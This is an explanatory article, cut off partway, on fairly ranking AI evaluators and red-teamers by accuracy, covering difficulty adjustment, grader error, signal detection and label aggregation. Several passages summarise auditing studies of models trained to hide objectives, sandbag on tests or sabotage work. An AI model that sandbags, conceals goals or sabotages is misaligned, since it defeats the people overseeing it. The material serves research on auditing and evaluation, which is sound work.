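# Ranking AI evaluators and red-teamers by accuracy when their tasks differ in difficulty and timing

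## What is being ranked, and why a plain success rate misleads

An AI evaluator gives a verdict, a score or a probability about an AI model or its output. A red-teamer searches for ways to make an AI model fail. Either can be a person or an automated system. Developers, governments and other buyers pay for both kinds of work and want to know who does it best. The simplest way to rank them is by success rate, which is the percentage of the time that an evaluator is right or a red-teamer produces a failure.

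Ranking people by success rate works when they have all done the same tasks under the same conditions. Usually some get easy tasks and others get hard ones, and some work in March and others in October, so the rate reflects the assignment as well as the skill. This can be enough to rank the worse of two evaluators higher. Most of the remedies come from other fields that met the problem long ago, including education, where pupils sat different exam papers; forecasting tournaments, where entrants picked their own questions; and surgery, where some surgeons had sicker patients than others.

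New audit laws make the question more pressing. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, calls for auditors of "demonstrated competence". Developers must also publish how far they involved outside evaluators in their risk assessments, which gives laboratories that admit such evaluators a reason to choose them well. California's AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law from 1 January 2029, though a later executive order brought some deadlines forward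 by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registrants must explain the basis of any accuracy claims they make, according to the enacted text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These audits examine a company's compliance rather than the model itself, and neither the Illinois competence clause nor California's registration requirements call for a record of how often an auditor has been right.

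### Judging and searching

An evaluator judges a case that already exists, such as a chatbot's reply to a question about drug doses. The evaluator may decide whether the reply is safe, score it from 1 to 10, or give a probability, such as 0.7, that it contains an error. Evaluators can be people or language models, which are called LLM judges in this role. Either can err by passing a faulty reply or flagging a sound one. To compute accuracy, somebody compares the evaluator's verdicts with an answer key, which contains the verdicts treated as correct.

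In a search, a red-teamer tries to make a target AI model or system fail within a budget of attempts, hours or money. A human red-teamer may spend a day on a handful of ideas, while an automated one runs through thousands of attempts. The search ends when the red-teamer finds a failure or the budget runs out.

A confirmed failure proves that the target can fail, but an empty search proves very little. The target may be robust, the red-teamer may be weak, or another ten hours might have been enough to find a failure. An evaluator who passes a faulty reply has made a mistake, which can be checked against the answer key. A red-teamer who finds nothing may have made no mistake, because there may have been nothing to find within the budget. A red-teamer's success rate therefore depends on the target and the budget as well as on skill, and a ranking has to account for both.

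An "item" is one task, which for an evaluator is a single case to judge and for a red-teamer is a target, a goal to achieve against it, and a budget for trying. The same person may do both kinds of work, but someone who is good at finding attacks may not be a reliable judge of the results, so it is safer to rank the two skills separately.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Three terms from item response theory make the problem easier to state. This theory is a family of statistical models that examiners developed to compare pupils who had answered different questions. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues' *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* extended these models to people who forecast political events.

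*Ability* is an evaluator's or red-teamer's estimated skill. An item's *difficulty* is the ability needed for a 50% chance of success on it. Both are on the same scale, so one can be subtracted from the other. In the Rasch model, the simplest of the family, the chance of success depends only on this difference. An evaluator whose ability is well above an item's difficulty will nearly always get it right.

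*Discrimination* is how sharply an item separates stronger evaluators from weaker ones, and it is distinct from difficulty. For example, an average evaluator might get each of two items right half the time. On the first, a strong evaluator is right 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. On the second, the figures are 55% and 45%, perhaps because the case is so vague that even an expert is close to guessing. The items are equally difficult, but a right answer on the second is only weak evidence of skill.

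### Three meanings of timing

"Timing" can mean the calendar date of the work, the time left before the answer becomes known, or the time the evaluator or red-teamer spends. These meanings are easy to confuse, and they need different corrections.

The calendar date matters because AI systems change. A developer can strengthen a target's defences between March and October without renaming it, so two red-teamers who report on "the same" model may have faced different ones. Evaluators can change too. If a provider updates the model underlying an LLM judge, the judge is a new evaluator for ranking purposes, even if its name stays the same.

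When the verdict is a prediction, its difficulty depends on how much time is left before the answer becomes known. For example, predicting whether users will report a serious failure in a new model within 90 days of its release is hard on the first day but much easier on the eighty-ninth, when the answer is nearly known. Merkle and colleagues similarly note that a forecaster who predicts rain for next week will naturally look worse than one who predicts rain for tomorrow. They record the time remaining as the number of days until the question expires.

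Time spent is the hours or attempts that go into an item. Two red-teamers can start on the same morning against the same target, and one may stop after four hours while the other continues for forty. The extra hours are partly an unfair advantage that the comparison should adjust for. But if both find the same failure, the one who needed only four hours did better, and the comparison should reward that speed, which many buyers would pay for.

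### A reversal, worked in full

Suppose evaluators A and B each judge 100 chatbot replies. A gets 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, while B gets 20 easy and 80 hard.

| Evaluator | Easy cases | Hard cases | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 8 of 20 right (40%) | 80% |
| B | 19 of 20 right (95%) | 44 of 80 right (55%) | 63% |

B beats A by 5 percentage points on the easy cases and by 15 on the hard ones. On the plain success rate B loses by 17. There is no error in the table. Each overall rate is an average of the two separate rates, and the weights are the shares of easy and hard cases that the evaluator happened to receive:

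A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

B: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63%

The remedy, in this simple case, is to give both evaluators the same weights. B then scores higher on either workload. On A's workload, B would have scored 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%, against A's 80%. On B's workload, A would have scored 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, against B's 63%. B's overall success rate was lower than A's because having B's workload instead of A's lowered B's score by 24 points (from 87% to 63%), more than the 7 points by which B beats A on A's workload. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

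More data would not help. If A and B each judged 10,000 cases in the same proportions, at the same underlying rates, the totals would settle ever more firmly around 80% and 63%, and the ranking would be just as wrong with a much smaller margin of error. (Small samples are a separate problem. Eight right out of 20 is weak evidence that A's true rate on hard cases is 40%, so the example treats all four rates as long-run figures.)

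The imbalance can also be deliberate. A manager who has noticed that B is good will tend to give B the hard cases, which lowers B's success rate. An evaluator who can choose cases and knows that a ranking is coming has a reason to pick easy ones. In both situations, taking on hard cases lowers an evaluator's plain success rate, even though a buyer would want evaluators to take them on. The same happens with red-teamers if "easy" and "hard" stand for weakly and strongly defended targets, because the specialist whom everybody calls in for the toughest systems ends up with the poorest record.

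The example is simple because B is better on both easy and hard cases. Suppose B were right on only 85% of easy cases, with the other three rates unchanged. A would then be the better choice for workloads with more than three-quarters easy cases, and B for workloads with fewer. No adjustment can produce a single correct order, because the answer depends on the work the buyer wants done, so anyone who publishes a ranking has to state the mix of items it assumes.

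The example also labels items as "easy" or "hard", but real items come without labels. If 40% of evaluators get an item right, it may be a hard item, or it may have gone mostly to weak evaluators. Judging the evaluators requires knowing how hard the items were, and the most direct evidence of that is how the evaluators did. Separating ability from difficulty requires a statistical model that estimates both together, and the items that different evaluators handle must overlap or be linked in some other way.

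### When a plain average is fair

Merkle and colleagues list three conditions under which analysts have traditionally used average accuracy to compare people: everyone has answered the same items, each item is equally difficult for everyone, and all the items measure ability equally well. If all three hold, an ordinary average is a reasonable basis for a ranking. Some items can still be harder than others, since everyone answers the same mix. In AI evaluation, there are good reasons to expect each condition to fail.

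The easiest condition to check is that everyone answers the same items, but it is hard to meet even when organisers encourage people to answer as many as they can. In the tournament data that Merkle and colleagues used, 1,593 people submitted forecasts on 199 questions. The researchers kept only the 241 participants who had responded to nearly all of 133 two-answer questions. This solved the problem of missing answers, but, as they acknowledge, frequent forecasters differ from other participants. The imbalance is likely to be greater when humans are compared with machines, because an LLM judge can work through a whole test set overnight, while a toxicologist may manage a few dozen cases in an afternoon. Compliance audits are the extreme case, since auditors have no items in common if each developer hires one auditor and no two developers hire the same one. Merkle and colleagues give a similar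 example of two weather forecasters, one predicting rain in Seattle and the other in Phoenix.

The same item can be harder for one evaluator than for another. In forecasting, the difficulty depends on how early the forecaster answers. In AI work, it also depends on access, since an evaluator who can read a system's internal logs has an easier job than one who sees only its replies. Such differences could arise in audits under the Illinois bill, which lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor review material on its premises. One company's auditor may therefore work under much tighter rules than another's. California's AB 1405 makes such handicaps visible by requiring the auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available. Background knowledge matters as well. A reply about a chemical process is easier for a chemist to evaluate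 than for a programmer, and a reply in Portuguese is harder for someone who has to translate it first. Differences in background knowledge are partly differences in real skill, which a ranking ought to count, so whether to correct for them depends on whether the buyer needs a specialist or a generalist.

The remaining condition, that items are equally good at showing skill, gets less attention. In political forecasting, organisers have to write new questions by hand and cannot reuse old ones, and Merkle and colleagues point out that the new questions may not be as good as the old ones. AI test makers also have to keep writing new items, because public items can end up in a model's training data and stop being valid tests. Some of the replacements will be poor at showing skill.

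Poor items distort a ranking most when evaluators receive different ones. In the earlier example, a strong evaluator is right 90% of the time on the sharp item and 55% of the time on the vague one. If that evaluator receives only vague items, they will score about 55%. A weaker evaluator, who is right 70% of the time on sharp items, will score about 70% if they receive only those. The weaker evaluator ranks higher even though all the items are equally difficult, so adjusting for difficulty alone would not fix the ranking. An item with a wrong answer key can be worse than a vague one, because better evaluators more often give the true verdict and are marked wrong for it.

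## Establishing which verdicts and reported failures are correct

Ranking evaluators by accuracy requires an answer key, and ranking red-teamers requires a way to confirm that the failures they report are real. Mistakes in either can favour one competitor over another, just as an uneven share of hard items can, and collecting more data does not remove these mistakes.

### Where an answer key comes from

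An organiser can plant failures in a model, wait for later events, ask experts, or write a rubric that defines what counts as a failure.

The organiser can check predictions, such as the earlier one about whether users will report a serious failure within 90 days, by waiting to see what happens. Nobody has to judge the evaluator's reasoning. But this takes time, and a good warning can prevent the failure it predicts. If the developer reads the evaluation and patches the flaw, the evaluator's forecast is recorded as wrong. A lack of user reports is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since users may not notice a failure or bother to report it.

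Experts can judge cases that no later event will settle, such as whether a reply about drug doses was safe. Ideally, several specialists judge each case without seeing the evaluators' verdicts, then resolve their disagreements by discussion or a vote. Scoring evaluators against the resulting answer key assumes that the experts are always right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit. It takes human judgment as the truth and supposes that people either agree or have a protocol for settling disputes. When experts often split three to two, some entries in the key are little more reliable than chance.

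Rubrics are cheaper and more consistent, but a response can satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports many such cases in public tests of LLM judges. Some test makers insert an error into one of two answers and mark the other as better, but the error-free answer may be so terse that the flawed one is still more useful. In one item, on business etiquette in Japan, the supposedly better answer includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

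Red-teaming has the same problem, because someone has to decide whether the target's response was a failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for an earlier comparison of attack methods. Each prompt was supposed to request something that AI providers' policies forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten prompts about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A red-teamer who obtained answers to all ten would have a perfect success rate, even though only one answer would clearly violate the policy.

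### Planted failures

Planting a flaw in a model removes most of the doubt about what is true. Researchers train the flaw into the model, give the model to auditors who do not know what the flaw is, and see whether they find it. Marks and colleagues did this with four human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the rewards used to train it, and three of the four teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

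A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated investigator that avoids this problem by starting every run with no memory of previous ones. On the game devised by Marks and colleagues, it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The success rate rose to 42% when additional software pooled the findings of many parallel runs. Anthropic used this game while developing the investigator, so the investigator might do worse on a new one.

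Sheshadri and colleagues extended the method to 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After a fixed amount of investigation, it submitted ten guesses, and an LLM judge counted the run as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

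The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, success fell from 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession to 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On these hardest models, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points, so a ranking of tools on the easy models would have been close to useless for the hard ones.

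The order also varied by behaviour. When the agent could read reports from Petri, an automated auditing program, it detected a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with ordinary chat. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the figures were 37 with Petri's reports and 60 without. By choosing which failures to plant, an organiser therefore decides who is likely to come top.

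AuditBench measures how often auditors find planted flaws but does not directly measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted flaw, so an auditor who suspects every model is not penalised, and allowing ten guesses per run encourages guessing. The base model also had quirks, but an agent that correctly reported one would have got no credit because the answer key listed only the planted behaviour.

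To measure false alarms, the organiser has to include sound models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did so in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means concealing one's true ability on a test. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three benign ones, some with harmless oddities meant to arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to say which were which, and then another 80 with permission to train the models further. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that they gave:

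| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign | 95% | 95% |

If a probability above 50% counts as a verdict of sandbagging, the auditors judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, but wrongly flagged all three benign models in the first and two of them in the second. The score also depends on whether the answer key records only which models sandbagged or also the tasks on which they did so. Oak counts as a success in the first phase, yet the auditors were most confident (92%) that it was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems, where it was not. It was sandbagging only on a set of hacking exercises, to which they gave 75%.

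A month later the results of another blind game looked far better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, and the researcher found the other two by reading individual transcripts. These results don't show that this auditor was better than the team in the sandbagging game, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment, whereas the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model. There were also only five verdicts, and someone guessing by coin flip would get all five right in one game out of 32 on average.

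Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant flaws leaves traces that could make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues also have the opposite worry, that sandbagging trained in deliberately may be better hidden than sandbagging that arises by accident. Success with planted failures is good evidence of skill at finding that kind of failure, but the organiser still has to argue that the skill carries over to natural ones.

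### When the grader makes mistakes

Most red-teaming produces far too many responses for experts to read, so an LLM judge usually decides which ones count as failures. This grader has a hit rate, the share of real failures that it counts, and a false-alarm rate, the share of sound responses that it counts by mistake. If *p* is the red-teamer's true success rate, then on average:

observed rate = *p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

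Suppose red-teamers C and D both truly succeed 30% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of real failures for each. C's attempts produce responses that are easy to grade, and the grader's false-alarm rate on them is 5%. D's attempts produce rambling responses that often look harmful but aren't, and the false-alarm rate on those is 25%.

C: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 30.5%

D: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 44.5%

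D appears much better than C but is no better. Even if C's true rate were 40%, C would score only 39% and still rank below D.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

C: (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.30

D: (0.445 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.30

Lee and colleagues credit this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The correction requires a calibration set, a sample of responses that both the grader and human experts have judged. If the grader is barely better than chance, the denominator is close to zero and the corrected rate becomes very unstable.

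The correction also widens the margin of error, because the calibration set gives only estimates of the grader's two rates. Suppose C and D each make 400 attempts, and for each, experts check the grader on 100 real failures and 100 sound responses. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 95% margins are about ±7 percentage points for C and ±12 for D. Without the correction, D's margin would have been only 5 points, but its score of 44.5% would have been wrong. More than half of the variance in D's corrected rate comes from the 100 sound responses used to estimate the false-alarm rate, so checking more sound responses would narrow D's margin more than making more attempts. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten examples of each kind to decide how to divide the remaining human effort.

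If the grader makes errors at the same rates for everybody, and its hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate, the observed rate in the formula rises with *p*. Ranking by observed rate then gives the correct order, even though the rates themselves are wrong. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that right-or-wrong verdicts can in this case yield a correct ranking without any answer key. It also proves that this does not hold in general for scores with three or more levels, even with unlimited data, which is one reason graded scales need their own treatment of harsh and lenient raters.

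Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft give reasons to doubt that a judge's error rates are the same for everyone being compared. They argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they represent comparable quantities and measure them accurately. The first condition fails if one red-teamer must succeed on a single try and another only once in hundreds of tries. The second can fail even when the judge has the same overall accuracy on both systems. In their example, two systems each truly fail 50% of the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. Those figures imply that the judge's hit and false-alarm rates are 0.90 and 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second.

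The example is hypothetical, but the paper cites similar real cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Mei and colleagues found that common judges may count certain kinds of nonsense from a target as a successful attack. A red-teamer whose methods tend to confuse the target can therefore benefit from false positives. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each method. A ranking of red-teamers would therefore need a calibration set for each one, or at least a check that the grader's error rates are similar for all of them.

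### Skill and threshold

Evaluators can differ both in skill and in how readily they flag a case, and both affect their hit and false-alarm rates. Suppose X flags 90% of real failures and 30% of sound cases, while Y flags 70% of real failures and 8% of sound cases. X catches more failures, but it also flags cases on weaker evidence.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each case gives the evaluator some degree of suspicion, that suspicion is higher on average for real failures, and that the evaluator flags a case when suspicion passes a personal threshold. The statistic *d*-prime is the distance between the average suspicion for failures and for sound cases, in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, then:

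*d*-prime = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.282.

X: 1.282 − (−0.524) = 1.81

Y: 0.524 − (−1.405) = 1.93

By this measure Y is slightly more skilled. If X became strict enough to lower its false-alarm rate to Y's 0.08, the model predicts that its hit rate would fall to about 0.66, below Y's 0.70. However, the difference in *d*-prime is only 0.12, and its standard error is about 0.31 with 100 real failures and 100 sound cases for each evaluator. It would take roughly 2,500 cases of each kind to tell the two apart with any confidence.

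Plain accuracy gives a different order depending on how common failures are:

| Share of cases that are real failures | X's accuracy | Y's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.0% | 89.8% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| 90% | 88.0% | 72.2% |

The order flips when about 52% of cases are real failures, even though neither evaluator changes between the rows. Many test sets contain a high proportion of failures, which favours evaluators who flag cases readily. The same evaluators will look poor on everyday traffic, where failures are rare.

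Someone who hires X gets X's threshold as well as X's skill, so a buyer cares about both. Among 1,000 cases with 100 real failures, X misses 10 and raises 270 false alarms, while Y misses 30 and raises 72. X is the better choice if a missed failure is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. If evaluators can adjust their thresholds on request, *d*-prime is the fairer basis for a ranking. Otherwise, it makes more sense to rank them by expected loss, at a stated share of failures and a stated weight for each kind of error.

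### Failures that nobody checked

All these calculations require knowing the truth about the cases the evaluator passed as well as those it flagged, but buyers tend to check only the flagged ones. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. They first encountered it in studies where mainly the patients who tested positive were given the definitive test.

In the example of 1,000 cases, X flags 360, of which 90 are real failures, and Y flags 142, of which 70 are real. A buyer who investigates only the flags finds that 25% of X's and 49% of Y's are correct. If the buyer assesses each evaluator alone, they do not learn about the 10 failures that X missed or the 30 that Y missed. A hit rate computed from the known failures is then 100% for each evaluator, because the buyer knows only about the failures it flagged.

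The buyer can correct for this by checking a random sample of the unflagged cases and scaling up the number of failures found. If the buyer checks one in ten, X's 640 unflagged cases yield about one real failure, which represents ten, and Y's 858 yield about three, which represent thirty. The estimated hit rates are then 90/(90 + 10) = 90% and 70/(70 + 30) = 70%, which match the true rates. Estimates based on only one or three failures are imprecise, so where failures are rare the sample needs to be larger than one in ten or weighted towards cases that look doubtful.

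Red-teamers' reports have the same gap. An organiser who examines only the reported failures can catch exaggeration but misses real failures that the red-teamer produced and did not recognise. With full logs, the organiser can also sample unreported attempts.

When several evaluators work on the same cases, each can also catch failures that the others miss. If X and Y make unrelated mistakes, both miss only 3 of the 100 failures (10% × 30%), but that number could be as high as 10 if their mistakes are related.

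### Working without an answer key

Sometimes there is no key and no money to make one. If several evaluators have judged the same cases, their agreement still carries information. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a procedure that estimates the correct verdicts and the evaluators' error rates together. It works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compute each evaluator's hit and false-alarm rates against the provisional answers.
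3. Use these rates to compute the probability that each case is a real failure, giving more weight to evaluators with better rates.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the majority verdicts, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In the following table, five evaluators judge eight replies, and 1 means that the evaluator called the reply a failure.

| Reply | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 | Majority |
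|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority finds four failures and four sound replies. Judged against these answers, E1 and E2 each flag all four failures, and E3, E4 and E5 each flag two. All five evaluators also flag one sound reply each. With so few cases, it is wise to add one imaginary flag and one imaginary pass to each count, so that no rate is exactly 0 or 1. The hit rate is then 5/6 for E1 and E2 and 3/6 for the others, and the false-alarm rate is 2/6 for all five.

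Reply 8 is the interesting one, because E1 and E2 stand against the other three. A flag from E1 is (5/6)/(2/6) = 2.5 times as likely for a real failure as for a sound reply, and so is a flag from E2. A pass from E3, E4 or E5 is (3/6)/(4/6) = 0.75 times as likely. Half of the provisional answers are failures, so the starting odds are 1 to 1, and the new odds are:

1 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 2.64

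These odds correspond to a probability of about 73% that reply 8 is a failure, contrary to the majority verdict. A second round raises the probability to 86%. E1 and E2 then have a hit rate of 0.82 and a false-alarm rate of 0.31, while the other three have rates of about 0.44 and 0.39, which is close to guessing. The procedure has produced both an answer key and a ranking from the verdicts alone.

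Dawid and Skene's procedure assumes that an evaluator's error rates are the same on every case. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, lets cases differ in difficulty. It gives each evaluator an ability *a* and each case a positive number *b*, which is small for difficult cases, and sets the probability of a correct verdict at 1/(1 + e^(−*ab*)). An evaluator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with *b* = 1 and 55% of the time on a case with *b* = 0.1. For an evaluator with an ability of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 51%. The fitting alternates between estimating verdicts and estimating abilities, much as before. A split vote like the one on reply 8 suggests a difficult case, so being outvoted on it lowers an evaluator's estimated ability less.

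Difficulty means different things in GLAD and the Rasch model. The Rasch model subtracts an item's difficulty from the evaluator's ability, so nearly everybody fails a hard enough item. GLAD multiplies ability by the case parameter *b*, so a hard case only moves everybody's chance of being correct towards 50%, which makes *b* closer to discrimination. GLAD therefore cannot represent a case that most competent evaluators get wrong in the same direction.

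### Judges that share their mistakes

Both methods assume that, once the true answer (and in GLAD the difficulty) is fixed, one evaluator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption commonly fails for LLM judges, which often have similar training data and designs. In the table above, E1 and E2 agree on all eight replies. If they are two products built on the same underlying model, E2's flag on reply 8 adds no evidence beyond E1's. Removing the duplicate factor of 2.5 lowers the odds from 2.64 to 1.05, or a probability of 51%, which is too close to even to overrule the majority with confidence.

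With more judges, shared mistakes can distort the whole ranking. Suppose nine LLM judges are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the judges are unanimous even when they are wrong. Now add a human expert who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of theirs. Dawid and Skene's procedure starts from the majority verdicts. The nine judges always agree with these verdicts, while the human agrees only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the procedure never revises them. It ranks the human last, despite the human being the most accurate of the ten, and the nine judges tie for first with apparently perfect records. GLAD does no better, because it treats near-unanimity as a sign that a case is easy.

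Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding judges does not always eliminate errors in the combined verdict. In their example, every judge is better than chance, but with some fixed probability the whole panel swings together to the wrong answer. If a method assumes the judges are independent, it treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, and its error rate stays above zero however many judges are added. A method that accounts for how the judges depend on one another can bring the error rate towards zero in the same situation.

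One alternative to the classical methods adds a term for each pair of judges that measures their tendency to vote together. If this tendency is the same for real failures and sound cases, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the overlap. If it differs, the pattern of agreement is also evidence, so the best rule must consider pairs of votes. This approach reportedly outperformed the classical methods on three real datasets, covering relevance, toxicity and summaries. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of judges, and agreement alone cannot show whether two judges agree because they are both right. A modest random sample of cases checked by experts is a more dependable safeguard, because it shows directly whether the judges share errors.

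### Finding mistakes in the key

Patterns of verdicts can also expose errors in an existing key. Stronger evaluators match the key more often than weaker ones on a sound item, even a very hard one, but less often on an item whose key is wrong. If 60% of weak evaluators, 35% of average ones and 10% of strong ones match the key, the most likely explanation is that the key is wrong and the strong evaluators are right.

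Land and Bikel turned this into a test and applied it to 114 AI models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They first estimated each model's ability from items that behaved normally. Then, for each item, they fitted two curves relating ability to the chance of matching the answer key, one rising toward 100% as ability increased and the other falling toward zero. The better the falling curve fits compared with the rising one, the more suspect the key. Of the 200 most suspect items, 95% had wrong keys. The falling curve fitted better on 874 items, and 81% of these had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the remaining items.

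These percentages rest on reference labels that another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned after comparing the opinions of several strong models. If the strong models share a misconception, they will all contradict a correct key, and the reference labels may well mark that key as wrong. Land and Bikel reduced the overlap between models by leaving out those whose results were nearly the same as another's, but a human expert still needs to check the most suspect items. The test is an efficient way to decide which to check first. A much simpler test, which counts how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, did nearly as well. Of its top 200 items, 91.5% had wrong keys, compared with 81.5% for GLAD.

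Wrong answer keys usually shrink the gap between good and poor evaluators. If 10% of keys are wrong at random, evaluators whose true accuracies are 95% and 85% will score 86% and 78%. Wrong keys can also lift a particular evaluator above its rivals. On the preference items that looked mislabelled, the LLM judge Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the faulty keys 78% of the time, versus 38% for comparable judges. It ranked high on the public leaderboard of one of the benchmarks concerned. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have included the faulty answers, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but they cannot tell which from its verdicts alone.

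## Assigning tasks so that evaluators can be compared

With a sound answer key, an organiser can mark every verdict, but comparing evaluators' marks also depends on who judged which items. The organiser decides this before work starts, and later analysis can use only the comparisons that the assignment allows. If the evaluators are split into two groups that share no items, their verdicts alone give no evidence about which group is better, however many verdicts there are.

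### Why unconnected groups cannot be ranked

Suppose one group judges chatbot replies about medicine and another judges replies about law, with no items and no evaluators in common. Now add the same number *c* to every ability and every difficulty in the law group. The difference between them, which is all that the Rasch model uses, does not change:

(ability + *c*) − (difficulty + *c*) = ability − difficulty

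The predictions for the law group stay the same, and those for the medicine group do not involve these numbers, so the predictions fit the verdicts equally well for any value of *c*.

For example, a law evaluator who is right 73% of the time might have an ability of 1 and face items with a difficulty of 0. An ability of 3 and a difficulty of 2 would also give 73%. If the best medicine evaluator has an ability of 2, the law evaluator could be better or worse.

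Software will often produce a ranking even when the groups are unconnected. Merkle and colleagues, for instance, assume that all abilities come from a single bell curve with an average of 0. With unconnected groups, this assumption would pull each group's average towards 0, so the two groups would come out about equal without any evidence that they are. This is a practical danger, since the leading entrants in one public forecasting ranking shared no questions.

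The problem is visible in a drawing with a dot for each evaluator, a dot for each item, and a line wherever an evaluator judges an item. The medicine and law groups form two separate pieces. If both groups also judge the same 20 anchor items, those items connect every evaluator to every other. Adding *c* to the law group would then change the anchors' difficulties and make the predictions for the medicine group worse, so *c* is no longer arbitrary.

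Two evaluators who have judged none of the same items can still be compared through a third evaluator who has judged some of each one's items. Merkle and colleagues cite Fischer's 1981 work on placing people on one scale when they have answered no common items.

Two connected groups can still share too few anchors for a useful comparison. If each group has six evaluators who are right about half the time on the anchors, the gap between the groups' success rates has a standard error of about 29 percentage points with one anchor and about 6.5 with 20. A single anchor may also happen to suit one group, as when lawyers find a question about medical negligence easy.

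### Four ways to assign items

The most informative design gives every item to every evaluator, and a plain average is then often good enough. The drawback is the time it takes. With 12 evaluators and 120 items, the organiser needs 1,440 verdicts, which take 240 hours at ten minutes each.

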